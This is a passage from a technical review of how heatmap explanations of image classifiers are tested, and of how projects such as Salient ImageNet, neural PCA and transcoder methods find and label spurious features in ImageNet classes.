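|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

A poor choice of filling can make useful heatmaps look useless. With black filling, a random order does as well as any heatmap, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the same HiResCAM maps do clearly better than random. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout, which adds class gradients to attention rollout, also swap ranks, but their confidence intervals overlap in every column, so that swap means little.

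Attention masking is the most principled of the four methods, but convolutional networks have no equivalent. Their filters run over every position, so anyone testing ResNet-50 has to fill the masked region with some pixel values. The sensible course is to try several fillings and trust only the results that hold for all of them.

The study also found that deletion tests favour maps made for a particular class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its area under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 for a random order. Part of a method's advantage may therefore come from using a specified class. A single unit's map is not made for any class, so it would be unfair to rank it against class maps by how much the model's confidence in a class falls.

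The classifier in this study was right on only 57 per cent of test scans. Poolpol and colleagues argue that this doesn't undermine their test, because a heatmap should be faithful even to a weak model. That seems right in principle, but results from one medical task and one architecture can't show which method is best for photographs.

Even if removed regions are filled in perfectly, a deletion test can mislead when an image contains duplicate evidence. Suppose a network outputs "drake" if it detects either a duck's head or water. Removing only one leaves the answer unchanged, so the deletion curve falls late even though the heatmap correctly highlighted both. Many photographs of ducks contain both, so a small effect from removing one region is weak evidence that the network does not use it.

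### Regions the network cannot see

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) tested heatmaps without any filling. They built a network that could not use the bottom of the picture, so any highlighting there had to be a mistake.

The researchers started with VGG16, a convolutional network that has fully connected layers after its last feature maps. They removed its final max pooling step, which left the last feature maps with 14 rows and 14 columns. The first fully connected layer has a separate weight for every cell, and they fixed all the weights for the bottom nine rows at zero. They traced the filters back to the photograph and found that the lowest 54 of its 224 pixel rows, or 24 per cent of the picture, could not affect the network's output. When trained on ImageNet, the network still classified images reasonably well, with 66.5 per cent accuracy,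 against 71.5 per cent for the same network without the zeroed weights.

For test images they stacked two animals of the same class, with one of them mainly in the part that the network could not see. One set of 100 images joined pieces of ImageNet photographs, and another 100 came from an image generator. For each heatmap $\Lambda$ they computed

$$\mu(\Lambda) = \frac{\|\Lambda_{\text{unseen}}\|_2}{\|\Lambda\|_2},$$

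the square root of the sum of squared values in the unseen strip, divided by the same quantity for the whole map. A correct map scores 0. A map with the same value everywhere would score $\sqrt{54/224}$, or about 0.49.

On the joined photographs, Grad-CAM averaged 0.227. Score-CAM, which weights each feature map by testing its effect on the class score instead of using gradients, did only slightly better, at 0.199. Eigen-CAM scored 0.517, worse than a flat map. HiResCAM scored exactly 0. The results on the generated images were similar.

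Grad-CAM makes this mistake because it averages the gradients over all cells, so a unit that responds to fur gets credit for the fur in the lower rows as well. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved a version of this for a small network with random weights, one convolutional layer and a final layer cut off from the lower half of the picture. With more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value in cell $(i,j)$ is at least

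$$c\,\|\mathbf{m}\|_2, \qquad \text{where } c = \frac{\tau^2\,(V-20)}{4hw}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{\pi V}}.$$

Here $V$ is the number of filters, $\tau^2$ is the variance of the random weights, $h$ by $w$ is the size of the feature maps, $h'$ by $w'$ is their size after max pooling, and $\mathbf{m}$ is the patch of pixels beneath the cell. Only the brightness of the patch, $\|\mathbf{m}\|_2$, differs from cell to cell. The formula doesn't depend on whether the network uses the cell, so Grad-CAM is expected to highlight any patch that isn't black.

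This particular failure can't occur in the maps used to build Salient ImageNet, because average pooling in ResNet-50 connects every cell to the class score. Taimeskhanov and colleagues left ResNet-type networks to future work.

Another of their results matters whenever a network's grid is enlarged to fit a photograph. The nine cut rows make up 64 per cent of the grid and would cover 144 rows of pixels if enlarged in the usual way. Only 54 of those pixel rows were out of the network's reach. The other 90 could still affect the answer, because the filters carried their content up into grid rows that the network used. HiResCAM's enlarged maps were blank over 61 per cent of the picture, so they left unmarked a band of more than a third of the image that the network could see. HiResCAM scored 0 because the test penalises highlighting in the wrong place but not missing highlighting in the right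 one.

The calculation gives the maximum distance at which a pixel can have any effect, and distant pixels may have very little effect in practice. Still, HiResCAM's map was wrong about the photograph even though it was exactly right about the grid.

### Planted shortcuts

These tests all evaluate the map itself, but someone checking a classifier wants to know whether heatmaps will reveal that it depends on something it shouldn't. To test this, researchers add a known signal, or shortcut, to the training images of one class, confirm that the trained network depends on it, and then look for it in the explanations.

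Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this for three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, methods that measure a network's response to a concept such as "stripes", and methods that rank the training images by their influence on an answer. They assumed that the user does not know what the planted signal is, as is normal when checking a real dataset, and measured how reliably each kind exposed the signal under various conditions.

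None of the three was effective when the user did not know the signal in advance. Signals that are hard to see, such as a blurred background, were especially difficult. For example, if a network depends on blur and the heatmap highlights the background, a person will think of the grass or sky in it.

Some heatmaps also appeared to show that a model depended on the spurious signal when it did not. A practitioner who sees the water highlighted and concludes that the classifier depends on water could therefore be wrong.

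*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion, claiming in its subtitle that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. Like Adebayo and colleagues, it compares explanations of models that learned a spurious signal with explanations of models that did not. This comparison can show that an explanation carries information about the shortcut. But someone checking a classifier trained on ImageNet has no version without the shortcut to compare it with, and has to recognise the problem from one model's maps. Both papers could be right, because a difference that a calculation can detect may not help a person looking at one picture.

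A shortcut can also be missing from the image under inspection. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows and put a red square in the bottom right corner of the training images with sheep. The network learned to treat the square as the sign of a sheep, and it often misclassified test photographs of sheep without the square as cows. For one of these errors, Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the sheep. It could not have highlighted the cause of the error, which was the absence of the square.

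Their remedy is to make the heatmap on a training image. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the network's loss and $\theta$ its weights. For a training example and a test example, they compute how far the two would push the weights in the same direction:

$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z^{\text{train}}),\; \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z^{\text{test}})\big).$$

A high value of $S$ means that a training step on the first example would probably reduce the loss on the second. They then take the gradient of $S$ with respect to the pixels of the training image, which shows which parts of the image are responsible for its influence. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the maps highlighted the square.

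Bacha and George also checked these maps with an insertion test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They kept the most influential 10 per cent of a training image's pixels, replaced the rest with the dataset's average, and trained the network on the resulting image for one step. The loss on the matching test image fell by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 when they kept a random 10 per cent. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they kept 70 per cent. This is decent evidence that the maps find influential pixels, although a bright square in a fixed corner is one of the easiest shortcuts to recognise once a map highlights it.

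Comparing many heatmaps might reveal patterns that single heatmaps don't. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) computes a heatmap for every image and groups similar heatmaps for a person to inspect. If a network recognises some horses by their shape and others by a copyright tag in the corner, the two kinds of heatmap should form separate groups. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans...*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested SpRAy on datasets in which they knew the spurious feature of every image.

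Most of Delzer and Bender's datasets had 1,000 images for training and validation. In the hardest version, the spurious feature agreed with the class in 98 per cent of them, leaving ten exceptions per class. On synthetic pictures of a small square, where the shortcut was the brightness of the background, SpRAy put all but three of the 1,000 images in the right group. It did much worse on photographs of faces, where the shortcut was the opacity of a watermark. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the four combinations of smile and watermark, was 51.3 per cent, about what we would expect if it relied on the watermark instead of the mouth. But only 6 of the 30 unsmiling faces that SpRAy identified as having a bold watermark had one. When the class was "blond" and the shortcut was the person's gender, they could not get usable groups.

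The watermark was in every picture, and only its opacity varied. A map that only located the watermark would highlight the same corner whether it was faint or bold. Location is therefore a poor guide when the network depends on how strong a feature is rather than whether it is present. The failure with gender is weaker evidence against heatmaps, because that classifier depended less on its shortcut and its maps may have had less to highlight. Ten exceptions per class is also a hard test for any grouping method.

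Sometimes SpRAy found something other than the planted shortcut. In images of tissue from two hospitals, where the shortcut was a difference in colour, it grouped the images by a black bar that covered part of a few of them. It often grouped photographs of faces by background colour instead of gender. These may have been real shortcuts that nobody planted, or false alarms. Delzer and Bender had no labels for these features, so they could not measure the classifier's accuracy with and without the bar. Every test with planted shortcuts has this limit, because researchers know the right answer only for what they planted.

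Their experience is also evidence against judging heatmaps by eye. On the faces, sensible-looking maps did not necessarily lead to good groups, while poor-looking maps of the synthetic squares often did. Automatic grouping almost never worked, so they drew the groups by hand after trying many settings. They doubt that someone who did not already know the shortcut would have reached the same result.

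### What faithfulness means for a map of one unit

Salient ImageNet uses maps of single units, and one part of their faithfulness doesn't have to be tested. A unit's value $F_k$ is the average of its feature map, so before scaling, the map contains exactly the numbers that the network averages. A map of raw pixel gradients has no comparable relation to the unit's value.

The sum does not guarantee that a map is informative about location, since a flat map with the value $F_k$ in every cell also averages to $F_k$. The unit's real feature map is better because its values are the ones the network computed at each position of the grid. But the sum still doesn't guarantee what people need from a labelled dataset, which is information about positions in the photograph, what the unit responds to, and eventually a different classifier.

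A bright cell on the grid may not mark the part of the photograph that made it bright. The most direct evidence comes from the experiment with the cut-off rows, where pixels up to 90 rows outside the enlarged area could affect the network's cells. ResNet-50's filters reach farther still, so no part of the photograph is certain to be irrelevant to a bright cell. A deletion test can measure how much the distant pixels matter, provided it records the unit's own value and not the confidence in a class. If covering the water region makes the water unit's value collapse, and covering an equal area elsewhere hardly changes it, the mask is in the right place. ResNet-50 needs the covered area to be filled with something, so the result should hold for several fillings.

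Randomising the weights helps very little in testing a single unit's map. Randomising the output weights leaves the map unchanged because the map does not use them. This is correct behaviour for a map of a unit, though it would count as a failure for a class map. Randomising the convolutional weights would change the map, which confirms that the map depends on what the network learned, but not that it highlights the right region.

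Deleting part of an image can't show whether a unit stands for one attribute, because covering a patch of water removes its colour, ripples and reflections together. Delzer and Bender note that heatmaps make it hard to judge the importance of concepts that overlap in the image, such as a background texture and a colour cast. A test has to change one attribute, such as the water's colour, while keeping the others the same, and then measure the unit's value. Planted signals make this possible because the researcher controls the attribute. The altered images that Singla and Feizi show their workers are a step towards this, since they show what raises the unit's response as well as where.

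A mask made from the robust model can't by itself show whether another classifier, the target, uses the region. It fails the randomisation test as badly as an edge detector does, because replacing all the target's weights with random numbers leaves the mask unchanged. To find out whether the target uses the region, one has to change the region and observe the target's output, as Singla and Feizi do by adding noise. Planted shortcuts could be used to check that procedure. A target trained to depend on a known mark should lose accuracy when the mark is corrupted, while a target trained without the shortcut should not.

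People who use the masks have a good reply to most of the criticism, because they use a robust network's heatmaps to find regions, not to explain the target model. People then name what is in each region, and an experiment on the target model tests whether it matters. Singla and colleagues already took this view in the Barlow paper when they treated the units as attributes of the data. A false alarm then only wastes some labelling effort. The red square is also less of a problem, because Singla and Feizi make masks on the photographs of a class that activate the unit most, where the feature should be present. Users of the masks also don't have to spot an unknown shortcut in one classifier's maps, the task at which explanations failed in Adebayo and colleagues' planted-shortcut study.

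This reply works for the regions that the masks cover. It relies heavily on the experiment that follows, which has the same weaknesses as deletion, since noise also fills the region with something else and the network may find the same evidence elsewhere in the image. The reply does not help with shortcuts that the robust network has no unit for, or that people can't recognise in a heatmap. For example, if photographs of one class tend to have blurred backgrounds, a unit might respond to the blur, but workers who saw its heatmap would most likely write "grass".

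## Choosing internal features and having people label them

The robust ResNet-50 behind Salient ImageNet has 2,048 units, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so there are about two million unit-class pairs. That is too many for people to label as core or spurious, and most aren't worth labelling because the unit adds almost nothing to the class score. Researchers therefore pick a few units per class and show people only those. This choice matters as much as the labelling, because a spurious feature that isn't selected never gets a label.

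### The importance score

Singla and Feizi rank units by their average contribution to the class score. They take the training photographs that the robust model assigns to class $c$, average the pooled value $F_k$ of unit $k$ over these photographs, and multiply the average by the unit's output weight for the class:

$$I_k^c = w_k^c \, \bar{F}_k^c.$$

They keep the five units with the highest $I_k^c$. The class score is a weighted sum, so the $I_k^c$ values of all 2,048 units, plus the bias, add up to the model's average score for the class on these photographs. A unit's importance is therefore exactly the amount it contributes to that average.

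Suppose four units respond to photographs of drakes:

| Unit | Average value | Weight for "drake" | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.20 |
| Head | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.96 |
| Reeds | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Sky | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.30 |

If only two units could be shown, people would see water and head. The sky unit has the highest average value, but its weight is so small that it barely affects the model's answer.

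The score uses the photographs that the model classifies as drakes, correctly or not. This seems to make no difference, because Neuhaus and colleagues report that averaging over the photographs labelled with the class instead gives the same top five units.

Five units per class is probably too few. In the first 232 classes that Singla and Feizi studied, people labelled at least 19 units spurious at every rank from first to fifth, with higher counts at ranks four and five. This pattern gives no reason to think that spurious features stop at rank six, and Singla and Feizi say that a thorough analysis may need more units.

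Looking further down the ranking would also help find features that have a large effect in a few photographs and none in the rest. These features have a low average effect, so units that respond to the typical photograph can rank above them.

### Neural PCA

In a hypothetical set of forty hummingbird photographs, six show a bird feeder. One unit responds to feeders and adds 4 points to the class score in those six photographs and nothing in the others, so its importance is 0.6. Two other units respond to the bird. Both add 2 points in the same half of the photographs and 1 point in the other half, so each has an importance of 1.5. The bird units take the top two places by importance, although they show the same thing, and the feeder unit ranks third. With five such bird units, the feeder unit would rank sixth and no worker would see it.

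Neuhaus and colleagues rank features by how much they vary within a class. They use principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method that finds the combinations of variables along which data vary most. For each training photograph $x$ of a class, they list the contributions of all units to the class score, $\psi_k(x) = w_k^c F_k(x)$, and subtract the class average $\bar\psi$. They then compute the covariance matrix of these lists and its eigenvectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$, which are directions at right angles to each other. Each eigenvector is a weighted combination of units. The contribution of component $l$ to the class score of a photograph is

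$$\alpha_l(x) = \Big(\sum_k v_{l,k}\Big)\,\big\langle v_l,\; \psi(x) - \bar\psi \big\rangle,$$

and the class score is the sum of these contributions plus a constant:

$$S_c(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l(x) + \sum_k \bar\psi_k + b_c.$$

If feeders are equally common in both halves of the photographs in the example, the feeder unit's contribution has a variance of 2.04, and the feeder becomes the first component. This component adds 3.4 points to the score of a photograph with a feeder and subtracts 0.6 from one without. The two bird units merge into a single component with a variance of 0.5. The remaining direction, the difference between the two bird units, has no variance.

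Neural PCA finds more varied groups of photographs because of this merging. The values of different components are uncorrelated over the class's training photographs, so no component can repeat a pattern of variation that another has captured. Single units can be correlated, so several of the top five may respond to the same kind of photograph.

Neural PCA can miss features that the importance score finds, and vice versa. Its components measure differences from the class average, so they leave out anything that contributes equally in every photograph. If the same amount of water surrounded every drake, no component would show the water, but the importance score would rank it highly. This is an extreme case because real photographs vary, but it is still better to use both methods than to replace one with the other.

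The network has as many components as units, so neural PCA also needs a way to choose among them. Neuhaus and colleagues take the 128 components with the largest variance. For each, they start from a plain grey image and change it to make $\alpha_l$ as large as possible, then check how confidently the network assigns the result to the class. They show people the ten components with the highest confidence. The confidence is informative because the procedure does not optimise it directly. If a picture made to maximise the feeder component contains a feeder and no bird, and the network still classifies it as a hummingbird, the feeder is probably harmful.

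For hummingbirds, Neuhaus and colleagues found the feeder in the second component. They confirmed that a feeder is visible in 15 per cent of the class's training photographs and that part of one is visible in another 15 per cent, which belong to the third component. They then compared the two methods on the robust network that Singla and Feizi had used. The five most important units picked out similar groups of photographs and missed the feeder, while the neural PCA components were more varied.

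Similar gaps appear in other classes. Neuhaus and colleagues later built Spurious ImageNet, a test set of real photographs for 100 classes, each paired with one spurious feature they had found using neural PCA. Salient ImageNet reports no spurious feature for 46 of these classes. The comparison favours neural PCA because the test set includes only classes where that method found a spurious feature, and the two projects also used different networks and labelling rules. Even so, a class without a spurious label in Salient ImageNet may well have spurious features.

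Spectral Relevance Analysis groups heatmaps instead of choosing units. According to Neuhaus and colleagues, a 2022 project by Christopher Anders and others applied this approach to ImageNet with a complex pipeline, but analysed only a few spurious features in 100 classes. Researchers have applied both the importance score and neural PCA to all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

### The feature attack

The amplified images that Singla and Feizi show workers come from a feature attack, which uses the same technique as an adversarial attack. Starting from a photograph $x$, it looks for the change $\delta$ that raises the unit's value most:

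$$x' = x + \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \rho} F_k(x+\delta).$$

The computer calculates how changing each pixel would affect the unit's value, adjusts all the pixels slightly to increase that value, and repeats. If the unit responds to wires, more and thicker wires appear in the image. This is one reason the network has to be robust.

Singla and Feizi take 25 steps of size 40 and set the limit $\rho$ to 500. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, two colour images of 224 by 224 pixels can't be more than about 388 apart, so on that scale the limit allows any change. Neuhaus and colleagues set $\rho$ to 30 to avoid the exaggerated patterns that feature attacks tend to produce.

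The result of an attack also depends on the image it starts from. Attacking a photograph of a hummingbird at a feeder strengthens something already there, and the result often looks much like the photograph. Starting from a grey image shows whether the attack produces a feeder when there was none, and whether a bird appears with it. Grey is clearly the better start for deciding whether a feature is harmful. Attacking the photograph may be more useful for finding which part of a cluttered scene a unit responds to, because a person can compare the two versions.

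### The task

The workers came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each task concerned one unit and one class, and the screen had two panels.

The left panel showed the five photographs on which the unit had its highest values, among those that the robust model assigned to the class. Below these, it showed the same photographs with heatmaps, titled "Highlighted visual attributes", and then the feature attacks, titled "Amplified visual attributes". The right panel described the class with its names, a broader category such as "invertebrates", a dictionary definition, links to Wikipedia and three example photographs.

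Workers then said whether the red region of the heatmaps mostly covered part of the main object, some other object, or the background. The instructions gave examples such as a lobster's legs for part of the main object, the baby in a bassinet for a separate object, and the water behind an albatross for the background. Workers also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and had to give a reason.

Five workers did each task, so three votes decided whether the feature was labelled core or spurious. A separate object and the background both counted as spurious, which is sensible because people could easily disagree about whether a branch under a bird is one or the other.

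To keep out careless workers, Singla and Feizi admitted only people who had completed at least 1,000 tasks on the site with an approval rate of 95 per cent or more. They rejected short or generic reasons and offered a bonus for detailed ones.

Workers were paid \$0.10 per task, an average of \$8 an hour. That implies about 45 seconds per answer, including the written reason, which is little time to study fifteen pictures and perhaps look up an unfamiliar class such as ruffed grouse. Labelling five units for all 1,000 classes takes 25,000 answers. At these rates, the labelling cost about \$2,500 before bonuses and took a little over 310 hours of work, while outlining five features per photograph by hand would take about 143,000 hours.

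### What the workers found

The first study covered 232 classes. Singla and Feizi ranked classes by how accurately a standard and a robust ResNet-50 classified them, then took the top 50 and bottom 50 from each ranking. Workers labelled 160 of the 1,160 class-unit pairs spurious, and 93 classes had at least one spurious feature. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", workers labelled all five units spurious.

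*Core Risk Minimization* (Singla and colleagues) repeats the study for the other 768 classes, and *Spuriosity Rankings* (Moayeri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the same expansion in more detail. The workers labelled 468 of the 3,840 new pairs spurious. Both papers give a total of 630 spurious pairs out of 5,000. The parts add up to 628, but the difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

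| | First 232 classes | Other 768 classes | Total as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of class and unit | 1,160 | 3,840 | 5,000 |
| Core | 1,000 | 3,372 | 4,370 |
| Spurious | 160 | 468 | 630 |
| Classes with a spurious feature | 93 | 264 | 357 |

The 264 in the table is the published total minus 93. On these figures, 40 per cent of the first group of classes and 34 per cent of the second had a spurious feature. The difference is smaller than one might expect, given that the first group contains the classes on which the networks did unusually well or badly. Spurious features seem to be common throughout ImageNet, regardless of how well a network does on the class.

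In 15 classes, all five units were spurious, so the features that add most to the score lie outside the object. The robust network may still use the object in those classes, since the remaining 2,043 units also contribute to the score.

### How far to trust the labels

The labels depend on the wording of the question. In their first trials, Singla and Feizi told workers that an attribute is spurious if it could be removed without changing the name of the object. Workers then labelled a dog's limbs spurious, which was correct under that definition because people can still recognise a dog when its legs are hidden. The final version of the question asks only whether the attribute is part of the object, which makes limbs core.

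The change makes the question easier to answer but narrows what the answer means. A core label does not show that the feature is necessary for recognising the object, or even that every such object has it. The formal definition uses the word "always", whereas the workers' question was about "some part of the main object". A buckle can be part of a purse, for example, even though some purses have no buckle. Some borderline cases depend on convention. Under the instructions, graffiti is not part of a freight car, though one could argue that the paint belongs to the car.

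That example also shows why the choice of units matters. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that Salient ImageNet has no spurious feature for "freight car", although neural PCA found that the class depends on graffiti. The workers were given the correct answer in their instructions. Probably either no graffiti unit was among the top five, or its heatmap covered so much of the wagon that the workers thought it was highlighting the wagon itself.

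Workers based their answers almost entirely on the heatmaps. Singla and Feizi counted more than 1,200 uses of the word "highlighted" in the reasons workers gave, and only 29 of "amplified". The count is crude, because workers gave 5,800 reasons, five for each of 1,160 tasks, and most must have used neither word. For a unit that responds to a barn spider's legs, one worker wrote only "Focus on spider". The instructions told workers to judge by the red region and consult the amplified images only when that region overlapped several objects. The low count therefore shows that workers followed the instructions, and is poor evidence that the amplified images are useless. In the Barlow study, half of the answers favoured the amplified images, alone or together with heatmaps.

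The labels are based on heatmaps, so faults in the heatmaps make the labels less reliable. The red region is coarse and can easily extend from the water onto a small duck. The heatmap of a unit that responds to the edge between the two would also cover some of each. The amplified images should resolve such cases, as they did for the unit whose heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, but only if workers notice the overlap and check those images.

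Workers can choose the right label without knowing exactly what a unit detects, which is much easier than naming what it detects. For one unit in photographs of ruffed grouse, some workers wrote that the heatmap focused on feathers, another wrote wing, and another wrote bird. All five chose "main object", and all of these descriptions support a core label.

Close votes are less reassuring. Moayeri and colleagues publish the answers for one unit in photographs of the alpine ibex, a mountain goat:

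| Answer | Confidence | What the worker saw |
|---|---|---|
| Main object | 4 | The ibex's leg and head |
| Background | 3 | The background |
| Background | 5 | A mountain behind the ibex |
| Main object | 3 | The ibex |
| Separate object | 5 | A mountain |

Workers voted three to two that the feature is spurious. It appears to be the mountain unit that *Core Risk Minimization* uses as its leading example. If one more worker had seen the leg instead of the mountain, the feature would have been labelled core for the ibex. The majority rule ignores the confidence ratings, which here total 13 points for "spurious" and 7 for "core". Keeping the vote count with each label would let users of the dataset leave out close cases, and the project's website shows all five answers for every pair.

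A simple calculation shows why this matters more for spurious labels than for core ones. Suppose that each worker gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The majority of five is then wrong with probability

$$1 - \sum_{m=3}^{5} \binom{5}{m}\, 0.8^m\, 0.2^{5-m} \approx 0.058.$$

If 4,370 pairs were truly core, about 250 of them would be mislabelled as spurious, a small fraction of the core features but a large number beside the 630 spurious ones. The 80 per cent is an assumption, and mistakes are not really independent, since all five workers look at the same heatmap and a misleading one could easily fool most of them at once. Still, because spurious features are rarer, even a fairly low error rate can make many of the spurious labels wrong, so it makes sense to look at the photographs before using a particular spurious label as evidence about a classifier.

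The first study had 205 workers, who gave about 28 answers each. Singla and Feizi report 5.66 tasks per worker, but that figure seems to count each task once, even though five people did it. The second study had 137 workers, who gave about 140 answers each. Giving more answers may make people better at the task, but it also gives each person's habits more influence over the labels.

### Features without a place in the picture

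Singla and Feizi warn that their method may fail for spurious signals that have no location, such as a person's gender or race. A heatmap can mark a face in red but can't show whether the unit responds to the eyes, the skin colour or the lighting. The workers' labels have the same limit, because the workers judge whether the red region lies on the object.

Moayeri and colleagues partly solve this problem by also looking at the photographs in which a unit has its lowest values. They used Celeb-A, a dataset of celebrity photographs, and trained a classifier to tell blond from brown hair. Training a new robust network for every dataset takes a lot of computation, so they kept the one trained on ImageNet and fitted only a new output layer, which takes minutes. The importance score then works as before.

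The heatmaps for some of the most important units highlighted the face instead of the hair. The people in the photographs with the highest values all appeared to be of one race, and those in the photographs with the lowest values appeared to be of another. This pattern would have been less clear from the heatmaps or the top photographs alone. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that the classifier may associate brown skin with brown hair, and that it would probably make mistakes on blond people with brown skin.

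On UTKFace, another face dataset, they examined the fifteen most important units per class and found a suit and tie for "male", the colour pink for "female" and glasses for "Indian". Pink is a colour, not an object, but the heatmap can at least show where it appears.

Comparing photographs with high and low values takes little effort and seems an obvious addition to the workers' task. But it still depends on someone noticing what differs between the two sets, which usually differ in several ways. For example, the people in the photographs with the lowest values might also be older or in brighter light. The researchers made these observations themselves, so it is uncertain whether crowd workers with 45 seconds would make the same ones.

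### One expert instead of five workers

Neuhaus and colleagues had a machine learning researcher label all 1,000 classes. For each component, the researcher saw the image generated from a grey starting image, the five training photographs with the highest $\alpha_l$, and Grad-CAM heatmaps for all six. A component counted as spurious only if the generated image mainly showed something outside the class, all five photographs contained it, and most of the heatmap lay outside the class object. A second person then checked every component the researcher had marked as spurious.

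| | Crowd labelling | Expert labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates per class | 5 units | 10 neural PCA components |
| Time | About 45 seconds per answer | About 45 seconds per class |
| Total time for 1,000 classes | About 310 hours | About 13 hours, plus the second check |
| Spurious features found | 630 | 322 |
| Classes affected | 357 | 230 |

The researcher marked 337 components, and 15 were dropped after the second person objected to them. The remaining 322 come from 230 classes according to the published paper, or 233 according to the preprint.

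The expert found half as many spurious features despite looking at twice as many candidates. The two projects were looking for different things, so this doesn't mean that half of the crowd's labels are wrong. Singla and Feizi wanted every feature that is not part of the object, while Neuhaus and colleagues wanted features that are harmful. For example, a unit that responds to water might be important for some water bird, and the crowd would label it spurious. The expert would not mark it if the image generated from grey showed a bird on the water. When Neuhaus and colleagues applied the weaker criteria to components from Singla and Feizi's network, they reported finding more spurious features than the single units had revealed.

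The second check covered only the components that the first researcher had marked, so it could remove false alarms but not recover anything the first researcher had overlooked. Forty-five seconds for ten components leaves less than five seconds for each, so oversights seem likely. The crowd procedure has five people look at every unit, so it checks for both kinds of error in the same way.

The expert's procedure is better for listing features that could make a classifier fail, because its criteria are closer to the definition of harm and it takes far less time. However, it doesn't supply core labels, because its "not spurious" category includes components that show the object, components that show a mixture, and components that nobody could interpret. A dataset with core masks needs someone to confirm that a feature is part of the object, and the crowd's question is the right one for that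 purpose.

### Labelling without people

In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) claim that no person is needed to search for spurious features in vision transformers. They compare how strongly a model relies on a feature with how often the feature occurs.

Each layer of a transformer contains a small network, called an MLP, that processes every token separately. Chen and colleagues train a second model, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of all the MLPs using only a few active features at a time. The hope is that each feature then stands for one recognisable concept. A feature $s$ writes a fixed list of numbers $d_{s,l}$ into each later layer $l$, and a feature $t$ responds to a fixed pattern $e_t$. The strength of the connection from $s$ to $t$ is

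$$w_{s \to t} = \Big\langle \sum_{l} d_{s,l},\; e_t \Big\rangle,$$

where the sum runs over the layers between the two. None of these numbers depends on a particular photograph.

For a given class, the method finds the feature with the most influence on the class score. For every feature that feeds into this one, it then records the strength of the connection and how often the two are active together in photographs of the class. The photographs come from ImageNet and two other datasets, to reduce the bias of any single collection. A feature with a strong connection counts as spurious if it is rarely active and causal if it is often active.

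Chen and colleagues show results for two classes in a transformer trained on ImageNet. The method picked out graffiti for "freight car" and the bird feeder for "hummingbird", both of which Neuhaus and colleagues had already found. This is encouraging, but two known cases can't show how often the method raises false alarms or what it misses.

They have stronger evidence that the connections affect the model's output. For 50 random ImageNet classes, they replaced the ten most strongly connected features with their average values, ranking features by connection strength multiplied by the frequency of joint activity. The transformer's accuracy fell from 70 to 44 per cent, but only to 66 per cent when they replaced random features. So the selected features do affect the answer, but the test does not show whether the rare ones are spurious.

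How often a feature appears may not always show whether it is causal or spurious. A hummingbird's spread tail may be visible in few photographs, so this rule could count it as spurious, even though it is part of the bird and good evidence of a hummingbird. Water surrounds drakes in most photographs, whichever dataset they come from, so the rule would probably call it causal. Frequency is a reasonable guide to features like the feeder, which appear in a minority of a class's photographs, but it can't replace asking workers whether a feature is part of the object. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that a person has to inspect the features to interpret them, so the method automates the search for features but still needs people to name them.

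Moayeri and colleagues suggest a more direct replacement for the workers. A segmentation model that accepts any class name could outline the object, and a program could label a feature spurious if most of its heatmap falls outside the outline. Since workers judged mainly by the heatmap, this would probably reproduce their answer in clear cases. It would be less reliable for small objects, where a coarse heatmap spills over the outline, and in close cases such as the ibex, where the result would depend on the threshold. Moayeri and colleagues did not measure how often the program would agree with the workers, though their 5,000 existing labels would make this easy.

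They also suggest using a vision-language model such as CLIP, which scores how well a text matches a picture. One would list possible spurious features for a class, such as "bird feeder", and sort the class's photographs by how well they match each phrase. If a classifier is about equally accurate on photographs that match a phrase well and those that match it badly, one discards the phrase. Testing a phrase takes very little work, so the list can be long. But a person or a language model must first think of each feature, and this difficulty led Singla and Feizi to start from the units of a network.

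## Extending the labels to a whole dataset and validating the masks

Most of the five workers may agree that a unit responds to water in photographs of drakes, but they have seen only five of the roughly 1,300 photographs of that class in ImageNet's training set. Singla and Feizi extend the label to more of them without further human labelling. They rank the photographs of the class by the unit's value $F_k$, keep the top 65 (5 per cent of the class), and compute the unit's neural activation map on each. Because the unit is spurious for "drake", all 65 maps become spurious masks. Singla and colleagues later used the top 260, or 20 per cent.

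This step assumes that within one class a unit responds to the same attribute in every photograph where its value is high. Singla and colleagues argue that we should expect this because a network learns to associate an attribute with a class only if many photographs of the class contain it. That is reasonable, but they don't specify how many photographs this takes, and the number differs from feature to feature.

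The hummingbird feeder shows where the assumption fails. By Neuhaus and colleagues' percentages, about 195 of the class's training photographs show a whole feeder and another 195 show part of one. If a unit ranked these photographs perfectly, its top 65 would all show a whole feeder, its top 260 would include 65 with only part of one, and from about rank 391 onwards there would be no feeder to mask. A feature present in 3 per cent of a class would appear in only 39 photographs, so even the top 65 would include some without it.

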